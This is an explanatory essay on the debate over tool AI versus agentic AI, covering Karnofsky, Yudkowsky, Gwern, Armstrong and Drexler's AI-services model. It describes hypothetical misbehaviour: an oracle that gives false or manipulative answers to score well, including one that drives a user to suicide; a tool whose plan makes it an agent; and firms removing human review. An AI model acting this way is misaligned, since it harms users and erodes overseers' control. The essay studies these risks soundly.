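# Tool AI, agents and Drexler's AI services: does competition push AI toward agency?

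## What was Karnofsky's tool AI, and why did Yudkowsky doubt it?

Tool AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence in which the machine works out which action scores best and a person decides whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, carries out actions itself. Holden Karnofsky suggested tool AI in May 2012 as a safer route to very powerful AI. People have since argued about whether such a tool would be safe and whether anyone would keep using tools once agents became available.

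Four people wrote the main texts. Holden Karnofsky cofounded GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, in 2007 and later the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him in June 2012. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using many AI services with limited tasks instead of one general agent.

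The dispute began with a charity evaluation. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why Karnofsky would not recommend it. As he summarised it, the institute's main worry was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Such a machine would probably have a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes that an idealised agent acts to maximise. The things people value are a tiny part of what such a rule could score highly. So unless the designers took great care, a machine powerful enough to reshape the world would turn it into something nobody wanted, and people would be unable to stop it. The institute hoped to work out the theory of a "Friendly" utility function before anyone built such a machine.

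Karnofsky agreed that a maximiser would be dangerous but doubted that an argument for its Friendliness would make it safe. Suppose a team wrote what it believed was an airtight argument that its utility function was Friendly, had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it, and switched the machine on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, mainly because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. A mistake in the goal or a flaw in the machine's model of the world would be enough to cause one. He preferred not to build a maximiser at all.

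### Reporting an action instead of executing it

His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result changes the settings and gets another. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but no single quantity drives its operation, and so he saw no reason for it to trick the driver. (Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, later questioned even this example, since Google tunes the product for traffic and advertising revenue.)

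He then generalised this into two steps. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give a high value of P.

Karnofsky had sketched this a year earlier, in emails that followed a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a few lines of pseudo-code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule U, runs through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from fixed data, and keeps the best:

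$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} \; U(\text{predict}(A, D))$$

The program is a tool only because its last line reports A*. If a programmer changes that line to execute A*, the program becomes an agent. The earlier lines, which contain everything that makes the system intelligent, stay the same.

Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles, the usual name for AIs confined to answering questions. He had encountered two versions of the oracle: a dangerous AI that people hold in a box by force, and an AI whose utility function makes it aim at helpful answers, which he thought was about as hard to design as a Friendly AI. In his view, a tool has no aim of either kind. He had made the distinction less firmly in 2011, when he told Tallinn that he thought of his "Google Maps AGI" as a form of oracle. Yudkowsky never accepted the distinction and called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

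Karnofsky expected AGI to come as a tool because he thought nearly all existing software, such as Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka, worked that way or easily could. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If programmers can find where the code moves from scoring actions to carrying them out, they can leave out the instructions for execution. Some designs, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might not separate these steps, but he argued that most of these would leave no room for a Friendly utility function either. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) treats this as a forecast of how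 AGI would work. That seems fair, though the forecast is as much about what builders will choose as about what machines can be.

Tallinn objected that if so little separates a tool from an agent, anyone can write a short "master" program that asks the tool for the best action, performs it and asks again. His example was a loop that keeps requesting the best data packets to send over the internet in order to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the conversion was probably easy. He claimed that a tool would not deliberately mislead a well-meaning user, not that it would be safe in bad hands. In the emails, he worried more about a person using a tool to gain control of the world than about someone attaching it to a runaway program.

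Karnofsky also did not want tools to stay fully dependent on people. Critics had objected that an AI needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to fetch more, and otherwise reports what data it lacks and how a person might get it. Its makers could then give it more autonomy one domain at a time, dropping particular steps of human review once experience showed that the process worked as intended. He described tool mode as a way to experiment towards a safe agent.

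### The race for power

Tallinn had raised a worry about competition between rivals in 2011. He wrote that if several groups each ran such a system, they would be under enormous strategic pressure to improve its predictions, cut the time it spends waiting for the next human interaction, and sabotage one another. Karnofsky agreed but thought the point barely relevant. He didn't foresee a long contest, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to win outright by using it to develop superweapons. He also thought a greedy owner would be afraid to let the machine act alone.

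Under the heading "Race for power", Karnofsky's 2012 post addressed a blunter version of the argument, that people will choose to build agents to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He replied that it was already conventional wisdom not to let a computer act in the world until one is very sure of it. A programmer who did so anyway, out of shortsighted greed, would be unlikely to apply Friendliness theory, because it would slow the project down. He concluded that the right protection was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

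This is a reasonable argument about where donors should send money, but it does much less to show that tools would last. Karnofsky accepted the incentive for the sake of argument and disputed only its implications for the institute's work. He also pictured the person racing ahead as a single reckless programmer. Tallinn's remark about waiting time fits a more ordinary case, in which a fairly careful company removes a review step because a competitor already has. Security against rogue launches would do little to prevent that.

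### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* appeared on 12 June 2012, with contributions from the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, and from Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might be the best design, but argued that building one safely would take much the same skills as building a Friendly agent. He thought that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but that problems arise when someone tries to write the program.

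Yudkowsky first questioned the loop over all possible actions. Google Maps does not check every route. If he were designing it, he would start with A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance left. If that proved too slow, he would try weighted A*, which gives the estimate more weight. It finishes sooner but guarantees only that the route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. An AGI facing open-ended problems, he argued, would not come close to the best answer. It would return a plan that scores well and that its particular algorithm can easily generate, so even a person who knew the scoring rule perfectly would not know what kind of plan to expect.

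Karnofsky imagined the core of the system as a human-like prediction procedure running on faster hardware. Yudkowsky also doubted that this would be enough. Researchers took about 30 years to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. Unaided human planning cannot do this, so they invented new algorithms and ran them on a computer cluster. A planner that beat humanity at such problems would need to do original research and write its own code.

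The tool then reports its plan to the user, who may be unable to check it. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of move sequences. An oracle might propose a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and people would be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen answers like this, the user is trusting the oracle without checking it. Karnofsky's scheme relies on a human in the loop, a person who must approve or carry out a step before the process continues, and that person's approval is worth little if they cannot judge the plan.

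Designers could require the system to produce plans and explanations that people understand. Yudkowsky thought this raised new problems, and he adapted an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is no cure, that the user will die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The user despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the answer gets a perfect score. This can happen when the designers reward accurate predictions. If they reward good outcomes instead, the best-scoring answer may be a falsehood that steers the user towards whatever the system counts as good. If they reward the user's happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

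The example does not quite apply to Karnofsky's design, in which nothing selects the wording for its effect on the reader. He made this explicit in the comments under the reply, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal reward-maximising agent. A program could compute AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed procedure, and answer questions about its effects by another fixed procedure. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by other means, and allow more automation only after many good results.

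Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has no readable policy to print, because its predictions come from a vast sum of programs that may represent the world in any way. His more general point, which I take to be the crux of their disagreement, was that every plan has too many effects to list. A plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house might, for example, destroy her music collection. To mention the right effects, the system needs a model of what the listener cares about, and it may also need to reason about which statements the listener will understand. If that is right, a fixed report works for road maps but fails for the plans that matter most.

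Karnofsky replied that ordinary developers solve this problem all the time. The raw calculations of Google Maps would mean nothing to him, but the route display tells him what he needs. Yudkowsky pointed to neural networks, whose classifications are hard to explain, and to the blend of 107 algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. Karnofsky later came much closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, he wrote that two techniques seemed to make transparency extremely hard to achieve: deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal adjusts it. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

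Yudkowsky also made a simpler, economic argument against Karnofsky's view that software naturally develops to advise humans. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval. Factory robots move parts themselves, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that communicates with them and overlook the rest. In most cases, he argued, human advice costs too much or adds too little. Programs that do use it, such as theorem-provers that need a person to suggest a route to the proof, mostly exist where the machine cannot yet do the task alone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the same reasoning to today's laboratories, which build agents because "it makes business sense".

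Karnofsky had told Tallinn that software stays advisory until people are very confident that it is safe to let it act. That probably describes some automation, but confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because a memory manager that had to wait for human approval would be useless whether or not its makers trusted it.

In a later comment in the same thread, Karnofsky responded to the objection that agents would be more efficient because they do not wait for people. He thought the tool approach was likely to produce a capable AGI faster than any approach that needed Friendliness theory, and that if he was wrong, the institute's theory would probably be of little value anyway. He was comparing tools with agents whose builders stop to prove them safe, and left out agents that builders develop by trial and error. By 2016, in the Open Philanthropy document, he thought reinforcement learning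 might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool.

In his 2012 comment, Karnofsky saw no clear way to resolve the rest of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. They had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful tools would be, and many details of the technology were unknown. His one suggestion was that the institute could give detailed examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed and something closer to proof in advance had been necessary.

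## Why did Gwern expect agents to outcompete tools?

Yudkowsky remarked in 2012 that human advice often does more harm than good. In 2016, Gwern used a similar idea to forecast that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, even if tools are safer. He argued that an agreement to use only tools would therefore not last long. He gave two reasons: agents avoid the delays, costs and mistakes of a person in the loop, and they become more intelligent than tools because the methods a system uses to choose actions also help it learn. Gwern considered the second reason more important, although it is probably the weaker one.

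Gwern has revised the essay several times since 2016, and some of its examples are later additions. His terms differ from Karnofsky's. Gwern's tool only classifies or predicts, and a person approves and carries out every action. His agent acts by itself and learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Karnofsky called any system that executes the actions it chooses an agent, however it learned to choose them.

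### The person in the loop

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and engineers make that step s times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a step takes a fraction f of a process's total time, speeding it up can make the whole process at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, even if the step becomes instant. For a step that takes 10% of the time, that is a gain of about 11%. Gwern applied this limit to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can't make the firm more than twice as fast.

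Suppose a machine works on a task for 10 hours, and a person then reviews the result for 1 hour. Dropping the review cuts the total from 11 hours to 10, which makes the process 1.1 times faster. If the machine were 10 times faster, it would need only 1 hour, and dropping the review would make the process 2 times faster. If the machine were 100 times faster, it would need 6 minutes, and dropping the review would make the process 11 times faster. The speedup from dropping the review is 1 + R/M, where R is the review time and M is the machine time. So the temptation to drop the review grows as the machine gets faster, even if the review remains just as useful.

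The time saved is one hour in all three cases, though. The hour matters a great deal to a firm that runs such tasks back to back, but very little to one that runs a single task each month. A firm can also hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which raises its output but doesn't shorten the wait for any one decision. The argument fits trading unusually well because waiting loses money. Gwern thought no firm could trade profitably with many people in its loops, so he was not surprised by the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital. When such a fast system fails, people may not find the fault before the losses mount.

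People also make mistakes, and Gwern's strongest example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were just misclicks. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game. Gwern's comparison with airlines is less convincing because accident records don't count the crashes that pilots prevent. He noted that human error causes most accidents and doubted whether pilots who oversee an autopilot make flights safer.

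Overseers may also lose the skill or the time to object. Gwern mentioned drivers who follow satellite navigation blindly, and the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. He saw signs that the workload was leading pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny, and expected the Pentagon to move gradually towards full autonomy despite its promises. He later added that by 2019 Pentagon white papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Similarly, he noted in a later footnote that the people whose ratings OpenAI used to train its language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong.

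Gwern also later added the example of YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves results, but little evidence about the disadvantages of requiring human approval, since nobody approved each recommendation under the old system either.

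All these cases rest on the claim that people want results, such as arriving at their destination or making a profit, rather than good directions or excellent advice about which stock to buy for a few microseconds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats several of these examples almost word for word. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) likewise predicts that firms with more agentic systems will earn more, because such systems will often do tasks better and more cheaply. It also lists military advantage, scientific prestige and a lack of regulation as pressures toward agency.

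Gwern admitted that some things could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, including regulation, fear of rare disasters, and failures that strike many systems at once, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones. But he thought the pressure to adopt them would always remain, and expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That condition matters because an agent that saves an hour per task but occasionally ruins its owner may well be considerably worse.

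There are also many options between a system that only advises and one that acts without limits. A commenter who works in high-frequency trading mostly agreed with the economic argument, but pointed out that trading programs, which he thought were among the most autonomous AIs in use, are allowed only a narrow range of actions. Someone replied that trading may be a special case, because nobody could specify the limits well in a messier job such as management. Another reader suggested that a development team test each new release against the previous one instead of checking every decision. One review then covers millions of decisions and adds almost no time to each. The released system is still an agent, which fits Gwern's forecast, but people can keep some control over it without approving each action.

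### Learning by choosing

The second argument starts from the fact that a system can learn much more from some data than from others. One example is active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label. In a simple case, a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every point below it has the label 0, and every point above it has the label 1. The program must locate the threshold to within 0.001. It first requests the label at 0.5, which reveals which half contains the threshold, and then keeps halving the remaining interval in the same way. After 10 labels the interval is 1/1,024 wide, which is narrow enough. If the points arrive at random instead, the program needs roughly 1,000 labels before some are likely to fall that close to the threshold. In general, locating the threshold to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) labels if the program chooses the points and about 1/ε if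 they are random.

Gwern cited this result and called it a toy problem. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a version in which the program picks its questions from a pool of about 1/ε unlabelled points. The program still has to collect the thousand points, so it reduces only the number of labels it needs.

Dasgupta also showed that the advantage can easily disappear. In one example, the data lie on a circle and the program looks for a straight line that separates the two labels. Every point is positive except those in one small slice, which holds a thousandth of the data and could be any of 1,000 slices. Each question rules out only one slice, so the program must check about 500 of them to have an even chance of finding the right one, however it chooses them. If the two labels divide the circle more evenly, the program soon finds an example of each at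 random and can then locate both boundaries by repeated halving.

According to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, savings as large as those in the threshold example typically appear only for fairly simple kinds of rule and when the labels are reliable. With very noisy labels, a classical result rules out any improvement over random sampling. Zhu recovered the savings by letting the program abstain when it is unsure, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess. One use he suggested is medicine, where the program could leave risky cases to a human expert, so that a person would again make the decisions where the program is least reliable.

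Gwern had more impressive evidence from reinforcement learning. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which took it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had not appeared in any human game. Programs that learn only from human games can mishandle simple but bad strategies, because good players' games contain no examples of them. The problem is harder for a robot arm, because a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. But a system that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts can make progress.

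This is strong evidence that trial and error helps during training, but it doesn't show that the finished system must act without approval. AlphaGo practised inside a simulated game, and its operators could have had it display its preferred move for a person to play, as Karnofsky imagined for chess programs.

Gwern also used the word "action" very broadly. He counted attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and methods that let a network compute for longer on hard inputs. He also counted programs that design whole networks and programs that search for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers normally fix before training. All of these can improve performance, but a network that uses attention to translate a letter and shows a person the result is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. So is a program that picks its own training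 settings. A program that asks for more labels is also a tool, because Karnofsky allowed tools a short list of safe ways to fetch data.

One sense can apply to a system without the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms hypotheses about the world and uses them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. The only action it can take is to compute those answers. Such a system could make many internal choices of the sort Gwern describes without ever acting in the world. However, the paper treats agency as a matter of degree and considers how the system might acquire some by accident.

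Gwern rejected a sharp line between internal and external actions. He thought there were many layers between the core of an algorithm and the outside world, and that a system could do more as it modelled and controlled more of them. An image classifier improves if it chooses which pictures to study from its dataset, and improves further if it can search the internet for informative pictures or learn from its users' reactions. Each step is small and useful, and none obviously turns the tool into an agent. The second argument therefore has some force even if attention and hyperparameter search are harmless, because developers who only want a better tool have reasons to keep extending its reach.

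### What the "trivial proof" leaves out

Gwern added a short argument that he called a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. Tools are therefore a special case of agents. If 𝒯 is the set of things a tool could do, 𝒜 is the larger set of things an agent could do, and V measures performance, then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} V(a) \;\ge\; \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} V(t)$$

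The mathematics is right, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have to work with whatever their training produces. Gwern partly acknowledged this problem, noting that his agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for exploration to improve its results. He also conceded that systems with more freedom are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and sometimes need more data, although he expected them to perform better in the end.

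V also leaves out the costs of training, accidents and oversight. With these costs included, the inequality would still hold if an agent that refrains from acting cost no more than a tool. But such an agent probably costs more, since somebody has to train it to refrain, check that it does, and pay for the damage when it doesn't. A company that counts these costs could reasonably prefer the tool for some jobs, even though the best agent would score higher.

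In a discussion of the essay, a reader objected that the same reasoning would show that nobody could align an AI with human values and stay competitive, because alignment also restricts what the AI may do. Gwern agreed that his proof would apply to alignment too, since an unaligned AI can always match an aligned one. But he thought the two might be equally intelligent, in which case aligned AIs could survive competition. He believed tools were different because researchers had repeatedly seen them fall behind, so a single developer who switched to agents would gain a large and growing advantage. The proof therefore adds very little to the argument, which depends on how far tools fall behind agents, and that varies from task to task.

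### Barak's reply, and the arrival of language models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern after large language models had become widespread. He thought the issue was specialisation more than competition, and did not claim that people must always stay involved or that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He argued that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data. A developer who wants an agent can then adapt the model with a little further training and some instructions. Barak called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimated that it accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5. Training on that scale takes trillions of adjustments, and a system could not make so many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

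Barak therefore disputed the argument about intelligence but not the economic one. His percentage applied to one generation of models and would fall if developers spent more on reinforcement learning. One critic agreed that training a network on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but replied that people can easily turn the network into an agent and face competitive pressure to do so. That reply seems right and is compatible with what Barak said.

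Other writers also separate the two arguments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that AI may not strictly need agency to reach superhuman performance, but still expects pressure to reduce human oversight to push systems towards autonomy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith observed that AI systems may benefit from specialising, as factory workers do, and that highly specialised systems may have less need to make plans and act on them. He still thought such planning useful for many tasks, and suspected that systems capable of it might be the most efficient to develop even where alternatives exist.

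In late 2021, Gwern wrote that his rebuttal of Karnofsky still basically stood, and cited reports that autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya. But his emphasis had shifted to how blurred the line between tools and agents had become. He compared agency to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which often turns up in software whose designers never intended it. He now thought of agency as the default, hard to keep out of any interestingly intelligent system, rather than as something engineers must work to add.

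A sceptic later told him that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, which nobody in the field had predicted. Gwern answered that they showed an enormous amount of it. He argued that people and other agents had produced the text the models learned from, so learning to predict it amounted to learning to imitate agents. The models also wrote plans without being asked. He recalled that within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. The sceptic accepted that the models would use whatever they were given, but saw no drive to change the world, since they responded and then stopped.

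Gwern and the sceptic were partly talking about different things, since Gwern meant the ability to act usefully and the sceptic meant a lasting aim. Still, the sceptic had a point about the 2016 essay, which had expected systems that learn from fixed data to fall behind. GPT-3 learned by predicting a fixed collection of text. Gwern could reply that GPT-3 depends on attention, which he counted as a kind of action, but a system can use attention whether or not a person approves what it does. The speed with which people connected GPT-3 to other software is much better evidence for his economic argument.

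### A plan to become an agent

Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*, one that doesn't depend on competition between firms. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources, possibly the most capable, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The conversion need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

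One commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only what the tool does, not what happens when a person carries out the plan. This is a gap in Karnofsky's proposal, though a person who understands the plan can still refuse it, and designers could exclude plans that modify the tool. The danger is greatest when the plan is too complicated for anyone to notice that it would turn the tool into an agent, which was Yudkowsky's worry about human review. Armstrong granted that the difference between tools and agents is clear only at the extremes. He could set up a toy case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, but he said that working out how far it applied to real systems was a much longer project.

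## Does Drexler's model of AI services answer Gwern?

Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) describes general intelligence as a growing set of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. He proposed this as an alternative to an AGI agent, meaning a single general system with open-ended goals. Some of the services are agents, but each does a task bounded in scope, time and resources, such as translating a document. This suggests an answer to Gwern, because people could use agents for particular jobs without building one general agent. The answer works only if a collection of services can compete with a single general system and owners keep the tasks bounded even when that costs them money. Critics have disputed both conditions.

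### Can many services compete with one general system?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler over several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Ngo gave his own post as an example of work that is hard to divide among services. He wrote it from an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading, that he kept revising. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to a separate essay-writing service. He thought a capable AI might well have distinct parts, but he expected developers to fall behind if they insisted on choosing each part's job and understanding everything the parts passed to each other.

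Ngo also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, building them once takes less work, and the resulting system is more useful if it can learn new jobs quickly. He thought such a system would be the sort of AGI people already worry about. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted the last step. A machine translator, for example, needs broad knowledge of the world but only translates. Shah conceded, however, that if researchers found a single learning algorithm that worked for everything, he would expect somebody to build an AGI agent with it, because the agent could bring economic benefits that services had not already captured.

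Developers have since come fairly close to that general learner with foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Matthew Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), argued that Drexler's report had missed them. Barnett had taken from it a picture in which companies train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads gradually. He used invented numbers to show why this would be wasteful. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. In billions of dollars, automating n tasks costs

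$$\text{separately: } 1000n \qquad\qquad \text{with a shared model: } 999 + n$$

The two methods cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks separate models cost $10 trillion and the shared model costs $1.009 trillion. Automation would therefore arrive more suddenly, and only a few companies could afford to train the best general models. Barnett still expected some specialisation afterwards, because small models are cheaper to run and a model that translates doesn't need the abilities needed to run a company.

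This is a strong argument for generality, but it doesn't show that the general model must be an agent. Barnett called GPT-4 "just a bounded service". Someone replied that all copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and roughly the same values, so if they ever pursued goals, they would behave more like one agent than like an economy of separate services. Barnett thought this was speculative, since nobody had seen the copies coordinate. Another participant remembered Drexler saying that the whole collection of services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building, in which case he never predicted that many companies would share the work. A bigger problem for Drexler is that he relies on diverse systems to find faults in each other's work, and systems adapted from the same model may share the same faults.

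A later defence of Drexler, based on a comparison with the human economy, answers Gwern more directly. The defenders accepted that tools may face pressure to become agents, but argued that "marginal agency isn't free" and that a service may do better by calling on another specialist than by taking on more of the job itself. They noted an exception, which economists call economies of scope: a petrol station can sell snacks cheaply because it already has the building and the staff. Barnett's foundation model has very large economies of scope. Agency has also turned out to be easy to add, at least in a crude form, as people found when they connected GPT-3 to a command line. The remaining drawbacks are mostly mistakes and the need for supervision, and the need for supervision gives owners a reason to grant more autonomy.

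### The cost of supervision

Peter McCluskey made this point in 2022 with an imaginary pizza company. At first its sole owner tells his cooks to follow his recipe exactly. With a few hundred employees he can still control every policy, but this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he stops giving detailed instructions and asks people to balance broad goals, such as tasty food and healthy food. To build an even larger business, he gives up managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that maximise their long-run profits. By then he hardly monitors how much they spend on developing new abilities, which is one of the things Drexler wants to limit in AI services. The owner gives up control because he runs out of time to supervise, even though nobody in the story wants an unbounded agent.

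McCluskey found Gwern's example of high-frequency trading less convincing. He argued that a firm could do all the learning and strategic planning before it switches the program on, and the program could then optimise only the next number it outputs. He expected this to make about as much money as an AI told to maximise returns over a long period. The need for speed would then favour agents, but only narrow ones. Chess worried him more, because the human partners of chess programs had eventually become a liability. Overall, he expected human-level services to arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level AI with broad goals.

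Ngo had applied similar reasoning to company leadership. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. Its separate AIs may then merge into one system with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

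Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, which are fast choices made while carrying out a plan, from strategic decisions, which are slower choices about goals and plans. Shah accepted that people would leave the tactical decisions to AI but expected them to keep making the strategic ones. The AI advisers would do most of the thinking, so a human check need not slow the company much. He compared this to following Google Maps while checking that the road ahead is open. Ngo replied that it was equivalent to an AI acting on its own while a person holds a finger over the stop button.

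Shah seems right about speed, since a company makes few strategic decisions. But Ngo's objection is about competence, and extra time doesn't help a person who can't tell a good plan from a bad one. If people can't judge the plans they approve, we may also learn very little about who is really deciding by counting their approvals.

### What Drexler changed and what he kept

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its overall model still fitted reality quite well, but admitted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models showed that one general system could provide many services. Unlike Barnett, Drexler concluded that generality helps specialisation, because a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role.

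He also said that language models had undercut one of his 2019 arguments "significantly (but not decisively)". He had objected that an AGI agent would have to pack an enormous variety of functions into one system, and language models had since done much of this. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that somebody would probably build them. However, he knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than services, and attributed their appeal to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

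That comes close to accepting Gwern's forecast while rejecting his explanation. Readers suggested other explanations. One thought a unified agent would react faster in a conflict than an organisation of services. Another pointed out that someone who wants more money might pay a lot for an agent that earns it with little supervision, even if services would do just as much for the productive economy. Drexler's case has a real gap here, because he compares what the two designs can produce, and the buyer may care about how little effort they require.

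In Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in June 2025, he tried to show that specialisation still pays. When developers make a model larger, they usually increase its training data in proportion, so the cost of training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For a model with N parameters,

$$\text{cost} \propto N^2$$

The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times as many parameters, and each would be cheaper to run. Drexler acknowledged that this comparison leaves out the work of choosing specialities, preparing data and coordinating the results, which he expects AI to make easier. It also leaves out duplication, since each of the hundred models may have to learn the same grammar and common sense. Avoiding that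 repetition was the advantage of Barnett's shared model.

Drexler now prefers an arrangement in which a general model directs specialised ones. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He wrote that such coordination, "not agency per se", is what matters. But Ngo had worried about this role in 2019. An overseer that assigns work to other services needs broad knowledge and may need to follow long plans, and if it has goals of its own, it can use every service to pursue them. Shah answered that developers could build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a system would be competitive. Drexler also warned that a model with minimal capabilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources.

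Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the start of 2026, describes how people could stay in charge. Several models propose competing plans, people choose a plan with advice from other AIs, specialised systems carry out limited parts of it, and further systems assess the results. *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, adds that current models show "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when given a task or role. He accepts that stronger forms of agency can come from reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices or companies' pursuit of profit. He regards these as avoidable risks and concludes that a unified autonomous AGI "seems useless, or worse".

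In the same essay, Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on his opponents, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only some designs that don't. This is an effective reply to the claim that intelligence always brings its own goals, but not to Gwern's argument about which designs people would choose. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime reader who recommends Drexler's work, lists when people would want agents among the "missing topics".

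### Agents in 2025 and 2026

In a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter said both sides of the old debate had been fairly wrong, since AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but was "extremely non-agentic". Another said he would admit to being very wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people or learn on the job, and none of this was because people had coordinated to prevent it.

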